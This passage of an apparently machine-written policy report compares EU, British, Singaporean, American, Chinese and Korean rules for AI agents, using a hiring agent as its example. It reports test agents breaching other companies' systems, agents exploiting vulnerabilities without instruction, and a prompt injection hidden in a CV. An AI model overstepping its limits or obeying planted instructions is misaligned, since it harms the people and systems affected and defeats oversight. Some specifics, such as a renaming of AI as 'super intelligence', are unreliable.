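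In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports, which Uuk includes in the same newsletter, that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Whether they are also matters for the automated monitoring that IMDA recommends.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

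#### The dispute over research

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market. The breaches happened during tests, so the exemption gives the companies an obvious defence.

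A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The Act does not count a model as general-purpose while its developer uses it only for research before release. The developer's duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents begin once it is on the market. An unreleased model could therefore be able to break into another company's systems without its developer having any of these duties. The commentary attributes the gap to legislators who had a finished product in mind.

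The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached real systems, but an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. Bloomberg's sources offered the Commission a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

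That argument looks strongest if the company already had a closely related model on the market, because it would then owe duties on systemic risk for that model. An escape during testing would be evidence of how well the company understood the danger. The argument looks weaker for a model that nobody outside the company had used. Euractiv also linked to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU of one breach under the Act. This suggests OpenAI thought a duty might apply, though a cautious company could notify the EU without conceding that it had to.

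If the exemption does cover the tests, Europe's binding law will have missed much the same conduct as Singapore's voluntary guidance for deployers.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission says more about agents in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

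Classification depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. This is difficult to apply to a general office agent that can both book travel and rank job applicants. The Commission treats a vendor as intending high-risk uses if it presents an agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose sales brochure promoted the agent for recruitment.

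An employer can also become a provider. If a company buys an agent that was not high-risk and uses it to screen applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Who holds those duties therefore depends partly on how the vendor marketed the agent. If the vendor advertised it broadly, the vendor should already be the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment, the employer would probably have to meet Articles 13 to 15 itself, which many employers could not do. IMDA's framework has no comparable rule and treats a company that repurposes an agent as an ordinary deployer.

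The European Commission would treat several agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it names agentic systems as an example of this. The rule would cover a hiring process in which one agent extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third drafts the invitations.

Adding a human checkpoint does not take an agent out of the high-risk class. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. Recruiters may override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common file format, but not for one that profiles people.

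Under IMDA's risk factors, by contrast, a company can judge its agent less risky if it adds approvals. The Commission's approach gives companies less reason to add a checkpoint for appearances. Its drawback is that an employer who reads every application gets the same classification as one who approves rankings in bulk, and the difference affects only how well each meets its duties.

### Does the Act fit agents?

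The Commission's view that the EU AI Act covers agents is persuasive. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned, however, that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition covers systems that infer how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence their surroundings. A command to send an email is not on this list, but the words "such as" leave it open, and an agent that sends a rejection has, by any ordinary reading, produced a decision that affects its surroundings.

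Osmond and Jego's objection that agents have no fixed intended purpose is harder to answer. The draft guidelines address it by treating an agent's purpose as broad unless the vendor narrows it. This should stop vendors from avoiding the law by being vague, but it could also make many office assistants high-risk even if customers only use them to summarise meetings. Vendors will probably respond with long lists of excluded uses, which would shift more responsibility to customers who ignore the lists.

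Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and divides work among them, because interactions between agents create risks that no single agent has. Treating a group of agents as one system settles their legal classification but leaves open how to supervise them. For supervision, the advice on agent sprawl and shared memory in version 1.5 of IMDA's framework is more useful to an engineer than anything the Commission has published on classification.

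More specific European guidance may follow. The AI Office has invited bids to evaluate the safety and security of agents, and in November its Advisory Forum discussed agents as one possible subject for future work.

### What data protection authorities ask

For most deployers in Europe, data protection law currently matters more than the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it place most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that uses a recruitment agent is normally the controller, even if it bought the agent from a vendor.

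Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a Tech Futures report on agentic AI in January 2026, two weeks before IMDA's framework. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, followed with its own guidance in February. Both regulators hold organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The ICO adds that long supply chains can make it hard to tell who is a controller and who processes data on another company's behalf. IMDA reaches a similar conclusion about accountability, but a European regulator can fine a company that fails to meet its responsibilities.

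The regulators are stricter than IMDA about purpose. An organisation must know why it is processing personal data before it starts, and the ICO warns against defining the purpose so broadly that an agent can do almost anything. For example, "helping the human resources department" would be a risky description for an agent with access to sick notes. France's regulator, the CNIL, has been more flexible towards developers. Under its 2025 recommendations, a company that trains a general-purpose system and cannot foresee every use may describe the type of system and its main capabilities. An employer that has already decided to screen applicants has much less reason to describe its purpose vaguely.

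An agent might also store in its memory a remark about an applicant's illness and use it when the same person applies again a year later. The AEPD advises organisations to limit what an agent retains and to keep the memories of different activities separate. IMDA also recommends limiting shared memory, but mainly to stop errors and attacks from spreading, whereas the AEPD bases its advice on people's legal rights over their data.

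These three documents give regulators' views on binding laws but are not binding themselves, so a company need not follow their advice if it complies with the law in another way.

#### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

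This rule can still apply when a recruiter signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws heavily on it. A recruiter who approves the agent's rejections fifty at a time could therefore put the employer in breach of Article 22. IMDA warns about the same behaviour, but treats it as a weakness in oversight for the company to correct.

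Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make such decisions on wider grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement. The ICO expects agents to increase the number of these decisions considerably.

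#### Other British regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on using AI agents with consumers. The authority tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does, much as they are for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance is advisory, but the authority can fine businesses up to 10% of global turnover for breaking the underlying consumer law. The Financial Conduct Authority has so far declined to write special rules for AI and expects banks and insurers to apply existing ones, including their duty to deliver good outcomes for customers and the personal accountability of senior managers. Singapore has taken a similar position on existing law, although IMDA's single framework is easier for companies to find than advice spread across several British regulators.

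### The job-screening agent in Europe, Britain and Singapore

If the company with 2,000 applications for 20 jobs were in France, it would already have to comply with the GDPR, including Article 22, and would probably need a data protection impact assessment before using the agent. The agent's vendor would have to make sure that applicants who correspond with the agent know it is an AI.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act would add duties for the employer itself. It would have to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it (Bluenotelogic, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). It would also have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months (INNOQ, *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). If current employees applied for the posts, the employer would have to inform them and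 their representatives before using the agent (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Most importantly for applicants, deployers that use a high-risk system in decisions about people will have to tell them so. Taylor Wessing lists this duty separately from the rule on interactive systems. It would cover applicants whom the agent never contacts, a group that IMDA's framework leaves out. A rejected applicant could also ask the employer to explain the agent's role in the decision.

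The Act also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. An ordinary private employer would usually not have to do this.

A British employer has no AI-specific duties, but it must comply with data protection law and the Equality Act, which prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or an agent ranks the applicants. Singapore's framework would advise the same employer to do many of the same things, and to have a person approve each rejection email, which is more specific than anything the European rules require.

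| | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | British data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The deployer | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the deployer | The controller, usually the employer |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Human oversight | Approval at significant or irreversible steps | The vendor designs for it; the employer assigns competent people | Human intervention on request after a significant automated decision |
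| Testing | Test the whole workflow before release and keep testing | The vendor tests before sale; the employer monitors use | No specific AI test; an impact assessment where risk is high |
| Incident reporting | No duty to report externally | The vendor reports serious incidents to the authorities; the employer alerts the vendor and the authorities | Report personal data breaches to the ICO, normally within 72 hours, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk |
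| Maximum penalty | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. Singapore's own data protection law, which applies whatever the framework recommends, also requires companies to report some breaches.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If the agent systematically marked down women, for instance, the vendor might have to report it even though nothing had crashed and no data had leaked. IMDA's framework would not require a Singapore employer that discovered the same bias to tell anyone.

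Some companies in Singapore will have to follow the EU's AI Act, because it covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. From December 2027, a Singapore firm that used AI to rank applicants for its Paris office would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties for those applicants. IMDA's advice would remain optional when the firm hired in Singapore.

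## How the United States and allied security agencies treat AI agents

The United States has nothing quite like IMDA's framework. Several agencies offer voluntary technical standards and security advice to companies that deploy agents there. The federal government has put far more pressure on the developers of the most capable models than on these companies, while a few states and cities regulate hiring software.

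On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In federal documents from October 2026 onward, "SI agent" means AI agent.

### Standards for agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidelines that companies in many countries use. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026, less than four weeks after IMDA published version 1.0. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers helping industry write standards, removing obstacles to shared protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. Its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

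By then, IMDA was already advising companies, while NIST was still mostly seeking their input. NIST set deadlines of 9 March for comments on agent security and 2 April for comments on agent identity.

The questions about identity came from *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper distinguishes between identification, authentication and authorisation. In the recruitment example, the applications database has to identify which agent is asking for a CV, verify that it isn't an impostor, and check whether it may open that file.

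They propose to reuse standards that companies already have, including SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. OAuth issues tokens that let one program use another within set limits. SCIM could create and cancel agents' identities across several systems. The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, already relies on OAuth.

Suppose the employer gives the screening agent a recruiter's password. The agent can then open everything the recruiter can, and the log will show that the recruiter rejected 1,900 people overnight. With OAuth, the agent could instead present a token that names the agent and the recruiter it works for, covers only the applications for the 20 open jobs, and expires after an hour. IMDA recommends much the same outcome, but an engineer who has read only its framework would still have to work out how to achieve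 it.

Booth and colleagues also raise three open questions. The first is how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict what the agent will do. The second is how to stop an agent from combining harmless pieces of data into something its user has no right to see. The third is how a log can reliably show which person authorised an action, even when the agent passed the work to another agent.

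The project would begin with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This makes the project manageable, but it postpones the problem of two organisations' agents dealing with each other, which worries Blycha and colleagues most.

### What NIST has produced since

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk by one of its authors. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post by two of the paper's authors, draws on these comments to describe bad habits that companies were reviving in their hurry to use agents. These include sharing passwords and using API keys, which are fixed codes that let a program use a service. API keys often grant broad access and don't prove who is using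 them, and companies leave them in logs and configuration files where others can find them. The post recommends short-lived credentials with narrow access. It also mentions tying a token to a secret key held by the agent, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.

The post also criticizes human approval. NIST warns that an agent that asks for permission too often trains its user to click "allow" just to stop the requests, as people sometimes do when attackers flood them with login requests. IMDA has the same concern about alert fatigue. One remedy in the post is an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions, which can reduce the number of requests. This could work well for access to files and tools, but it is less useful in recruitment, because a recruiter who approves a plan to score 2,000 applications has not reviewed any of the applicants.

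A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The centre has also released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" and leaves open whether a demonstration would be the best next step. Galluzzo's notice calls the demonstration "planned", so NIST probably intends to carry it out, but companies do not yet have a working example to copy.

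NIST's other work on agents is also unfinished. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents and ways to limit the damage, which is open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy should help security teams use the same words for the same attacks, which matters when a company compares two vendors' test results.

NIST's planned "overlays" may be the most consequential documents. Each selects and adapts security controls for one kind of AI system. The controls come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that federal agencies have to use, so overlays for agents could have more influence inside government than IMDA's advice has on private companies. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but the only draft material it offers is a January outline for predictive AI.

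Digital Health Insights lists résumé screening in the predictive category. The employer's agent therefore belongs in two categories, because it scores applicants like a predictive tool and then sends emails like an agent. A security team would have to combine the two overlays. The employer could not use either one to check whether the scores were fair, because the overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

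More than nine months after the initiative began, NIST has not finished a standard for agents. IMDA published two versions of its framework and a testing kit in less time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because guidance on what organisations should consider is quicker to write than a specification that products from different companies have to follow. If NIST finishes, an auditor will be able to check whether a company's tokens meet the standard, which is much easier than checking whether the company has considered something.

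### The security agencies' joint guidance

The closest American counterpart to IMDA's framework is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), which helps protect the country's networks and essential services, released it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of the other Five Eyes intelligence alliance members, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency did not sign, although it had published its own draft on securing agents more than six months earlier.

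MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* notes that the agencies wrote for developers and vendors as well as operators. Their audience is therefore wider than IMDA's. According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI Agent Guidance Risks and Best Practices*, the agencies focus on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

They sort the risks into five groups:

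- privilege, when an agent has more access than it needs
- design and configuration, when a poor setup leaves gaps before the agent starts work
- behaviour, when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended
- structure, when a failure spreads through connected agents and systems
- accountability, when people cannot reconstruct why an agent acted or who was responsible

Enterprise Security Tech describes scenarios from the guidance that illustrate the risk of excessive privilege. An attacker takes over an agent that has more permissions than it needs and uses it to approve payments or change contracts. The audit log looks normal because the agent had permission to take these actions. Better logging alone would not reveal this attack, and the surest defence is to withhold the permission.

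| | IMDA's framework | CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Only the tools and data the task needs | The same, with no broad access to sensitive data or critical systems |
| Identity | A unique, recorded identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department | A distinct identity for each agent, with strong authentication and continuous verification |
| Human approval | At high-stakes or irreversible steps, and for unusual behaviour | For high-impact actions, which the system's designers choose in advance |
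| Logging | Monitor the agent and match the response to the risk | Monitor the agent and keep records that people can use to trace its actions |
| Rollout | Experienced users and low-risk internal systems first | Low-risk tasks first, then gradual expansion |
| Fairness | One of five harms, with hiring as an example | No comparable advice |
| Customers and staff | Tell them about the agent and name a human contact | No comparable advice |
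| Work skills | Guard against the loss of entry-level skills | No comparable advice |

The first five rows show a lot of agreement between the two documents. A multinational company could satisfy both with one policy on permissions, approvals and logs. The agreement is weaker evidence that the advice works than it might seem, because both sets of officials started from the same security practice, including limits on software privileges that engineers used long before AI agents were sold.

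IMDA and CISA differ in how much risk they encourage a company to take. IMDA wants companies to use agents and leaves each one to decide what risk is tolerable. CISA and its partners tell organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. An employer that followed this advice literally might start with an agent that checks whether each application is complete, and add scoring later. It would not begin by giving an agent 2,000 strangers' CVs and an email tool.

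The last three rows follow from the agencies' job of protecting systems and information. Suppose the screening agent consistently gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children. If it has opened only permitted files, nobody has attacked it, and its log is complete, a security team could reasonably approve it. IMDA does tell the employer to look for this problem, though it provides no measure of fairness.

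### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In October 2026 the American agencies turned to incidents in which agents do things nobody told them to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises limits set by its operator, even if no outsider is harmed. They define near-misses separately, which should encourage companies to learn from cases in which an agent almost escaped its limits.

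An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker told the agent to take it. If the screening agent follows an instruction hidden in a CV and gives the applicant the top score, the employer has an ordinary security problem. If the agent decides by itself to search the payroll system for the salaries of similar employees, against the employer's rules, that could be a control incident. The distinction matters little to the people whose data the agent reads, but it helps investigators because the first case calls for better filtering of CVs and the second raises doubts about how the agent pursues its goals.

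Much of the preparation is similar to what IMDA's framework recommends, such as limiting access, restricting the network, and building a way to stop the agent quickly. But the American agencies are blunter about the agent itself. They advise organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a company should not rely on an agent to leave alone any security weaknesses it finds.

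The American practices also go further than IMDA's framework on disclosure. Three of the ten are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. IMDA gives no such general advice. The American practices are voluntary too, so a company can still keep an embarrassing incident to itself, but doing so would go against written government advice.

### Controls on the most capable models

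Federal policy is much less lenient toward developers. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department then went further, using export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

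That description seems fair. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request. But unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no published conditions for developers to meet. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

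Wang's distinction between developers and deployers helps explain why the American controls and IMDA's advice cannot replace each other. The American controls apply before release and concern what a model might enable anyone to do. IMDA's advice applies afterwards, when a particular company decides what its agent may access. Even thorough government tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would not show whether a recruiter in Singapore reads the agent's rejections of job applicants. A small model that Washington would never examine can also reject the wrong applicant as easily as a large one.

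The American controls can still affect deployers, including those in other countries. If a developer suddenly had to withdraw the model behind a screening agent, the vendor would need to switch models or suspend the service. The employer should then review the agent, as version 1.5 of IMDA's framework advises after any change of model. IMDA also recommends a fallback in case an agent fails, and the June withdrawal is a good reason to have one even if the agent works perfectly.

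### Hiring laws and the screening agent

An American employer with 2,000 job applications would have its firmest legal duties under discrimination law. Federal law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or software ranks the applicants. Some states and cities have added rules for such software.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if the AI has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to give notice when they use AI for these purposes. It also forbids using postal codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The law would cover the screening agent whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

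California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations on automated decisions in employment that took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for at least four years. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether and how well the employer tested the system for bias. This gives testing a legal value that it lacks in IMDA's framework. For example, an employer that submitted the same CV under different names, fixed any bias it found and kept the results could present them to the court.

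New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Unlike IMDA's framework, the law covers people who never exchange a message with the agent.

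The city's law has a large gap, however. Its rules cover a tool that produces a score only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore skip the audit by arguing that its recruiters treat the agent's score as one factor among several. The European Commission's draft guidelines would make it harder for a vendor to avoid the high-risk class.

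These three laws cover how the software ranks applicants and have little to do with what makes it an agent. A New York audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal that the agent had sent invitations to the wrong people or followed instructions hidden in white text in a CV. For those failures, the employer would have to rely on the voluntary advice, and IMDA's recommendation to test the whole workflow is more useful than anything in the hiring laws.

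## How other Asian governments treat AI agents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework. China followed in May with a national plan for AI agents, and Hong Kong's privacy regulator published guidance on them in August. The Korean act is the only statute of the three and the only one that does not single out agents.

### China's plan for agents

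Three central agencies issued China's guide on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

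The agencies define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Unlike IMDA, they cover more than software built on language models, and their examples include robots that clean, deliver goods or help in disaster rescue.

Half of the guide's 38 points describe uses that the government wants to encourage, from running power grids to preparing court documents, and ten deal with safety and oversight. The guide also supports an earlier State Council target for adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar products to pass 70% by 2027. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions had brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, concerns that IMDA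 largely shares.

The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls this "a typical top-down approach" and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up one. The contrast is fair for the choice of uses, because Beijing named 19 areas where it wants agents, while IMDA gave companies a list of risk factors and let them choose where to use agents.

#### Who decides, and where agents may work

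The Chinese agencies want to sort an agent's decisions into three groups: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. A purchasing agent, for example, might compare prices by itself, ask before placing an order, and leave any change of bank account to the user. The guide does not assign specific decisions to the groups, so it is less useful to product designers than IMDA's list of situations that call for a human checkpoint.

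The agencies also recommend that users keep the final say over whatever an agent does autonomously. This sounds stricter than IMDA's position, but it is likewise limited by how much people can review, and the agencies do not explain how a company should choose which actions to show its staff.

The larger difference is that the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries". They can also apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. IMDA's framework gives the state no such role. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Chinese agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

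#### Legal force

China's guide sets no effective date and no fines. Much of it tells officials to "explore", "study" or "encourage" something, which makes it closer to a government work plan than a code of conduct for companies. Regulators are to apply the filing, testing and recall measures in line with laws and regulations, so the guide probably gives them few new powers by itself. China has no general AI statute yet, although the State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

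Companies would still be unwise to ignore the guide. Geopolitechs expects market entry to cost more the closer an agent gets to areas such as finance, healthcare or the courts, because companies there will have to show test results and traceable records. This prediction seems reasonable, but it depends on sector rules that the guide mentions only as expected.

Chinese companies have already responded to binding rules in a related area, humanlike AI services. Those rules took effect on 15 July 2026. On 5 July, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were moving to disable customised agents.

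Chinese industry groups have taken up the call for self-regulation. An internet industry association issued the first pact, on agents and personal data, in July, with Baidu among the participants, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, issued a broader pact on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that a research institute under the industry ministry led the group, so this "self-discipline" involves a good deal of state guidance. Four of the pact's eight measures concern security, trust, internal governance and user protection, and the other four concern connecting agents to each other and spreading their use.

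### A public register or each company's own records

The guide's most distinctive idea is the agencies' proposal to "explore" platforms for registering agents. These platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and publish their declared capabilities. Users could also look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its interface protocols and its compliance certificates. The guide does not require registration.

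On 26 June, weeks after the May guide, China's market regulator released the country's first national standard on connecting agents, in seven parts. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that one part covers identity codes and that state television described the goal as a unified identity system for all agents. Other parts cover how agents discover each other, work together and call outside tools, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. The May guide supports mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that a general standard like this one is voluntary.

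IMDA's advice on identity addresses a different problem. A company that keeps records of its own agents can find out which one deleted a file and who was responsible, but those records don't help much with an outside agent. If an unknown firm's sales agent offers a Singapore builder cheap steel, the builder's records contain nothing about that agent. A register might at least identify the agent's developer and show whether anyone had certified the agent.

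The builder would still not know whether the agent had authority to offer that price. Authority comes from the company that deployed the agent, and the guide mentions developers but not deployers among the details to look up. As described so far, China's platform is more like a product catalogue than the registry Blycha and colleagues proposed, which would also cover authority.

A catalogue of agents would also be hard to keep accurate. Developers would declare each agent's capabilities, but a deployer could later add a tool for making payments. A certificate may be of little use after the supplier replaces the underlying model. Mostly reputable companies would join a voluntary register, and someone who had altered an agent to commit fraud would not list it.

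A comprehensive register also has a political drawback. Whoever runs it learns which agents are in use and how, and a government could use that information to watch businesses as well as to protect customers. Singapore's approach keeps the information inside each company, which is better for confidentiality, but outsiders, including regulators, may learn nothing about an agent until it has done some damage. The two approaches can work together, and a company whose agents appeared in a national register would still need its own record of which employee had authorised what.

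### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China warned about one agent platform, OpenClaw, before it had a general policy on agents. On 10 March 2026, its computer emergency agency said that OpenClaw's weak default settings could let an attacker take full control of a system (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers at about the same time. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites anonymous sources who described several versions of the notices. Some barred employees from installing OpenClaw at work or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others allowed it with prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing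 installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* is somewhat too broad. China's notices on OpenClaw applied to the state's own offices and companies, where the government was acting partly as an employer. Private companies such as Tencent and JD.com kept releasing OpenClaw apps, and local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to firms that built on it.

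For everyone else, the emergency agency and a cybersecurity association published advisory guidelines on 22 March, covering individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that individuals should run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights, and should keep sensitive personal data out of it. Under the guidelines, cloud providers should assess its security and better protect their servers.

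IMDA's technical advice on OpenClaw in May was similar to China's. Engineers in both countries faced the same software with the same open defaults, so this agreement is weak evidence about their governments' philosophies. The difference is that Beijing could order a state bank to remove the program, and appears to have been willing to do so within days.

### The job-screening agent in China

If the company with 2,000 applications for 20 jobs were in Shanghai, it would first need to know whether hiring counts as a sensitive sector, which the guide doesn't specify. The guide's point on human resources covers public job services, skills training, labour disputes and unpaid wages, but not private employers that rank applicants.

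The company could reasonably treat the agent as office software, in which case it would assess its own compliance and follow the rules of the platform that supplied the agent. A regulator could equally decide that software with so much influence over people's livelihoods belongs in the stricter group. The vendor might then have to file details of the agent, have it tested and recall it if it was faulty. A recall would deal with the fault for every employer using the product, which no single deployer in Singapore could do.

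The guide protects the applicants little better than IMDA's framework does. It gives the right to know and the final say to the user, and the user of a screening agent is the recruiter. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives applicants stronger protection. Article 24 lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them and refuse one made solely by automated means. As in Europe, the employer could face legal problems under this article if its recruiter approved rejections without reading them.

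### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Some coverage also called South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, a world first. Park (2026) described South Korea as the first nation to implement a comprehensive legal framework for AI. The EU's AI Act was older, but its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the description is defensible in the same narrow sense as MDDI's claim for Singapore.

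South Korea's Act imposes duties only for high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Most agents that run on language models will probably count at least as generative AI, so their providers would have to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI.

High-impact AI is the category in South Korea's AI law that matters most for hiring. Rhim's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* explains that it covers systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and that the law expressly mentions judgments about employment. Providers of these systems must plan for risks, document safety and reliability, arrange human oversight and protect users. IMDA advises deployers to do roughly the same, but a Korean provider that refuses can be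 ordered to comply.

#### Does the employer have duties?

The Act applies to "AI business operators". Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, summarises these as developers and deployers, but under the definition Rhim gives, a deployer counts only if it provides products or services that use AI. The vendor of the screening agent clearly qualifies. An employer in Seoul that bought the agent for its own hiring could argue that it does not, because it provides no AI service to anyone.

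Rhim, who writes for employers, is more cautious and suggests that the Act could cover a company whose AI tools materially affect people's rights. A careful employer would act on that view until the ministry or a court settles the matter, because documenting the agent and training a reviewer is a small burden compared with the consequences of being wrong.

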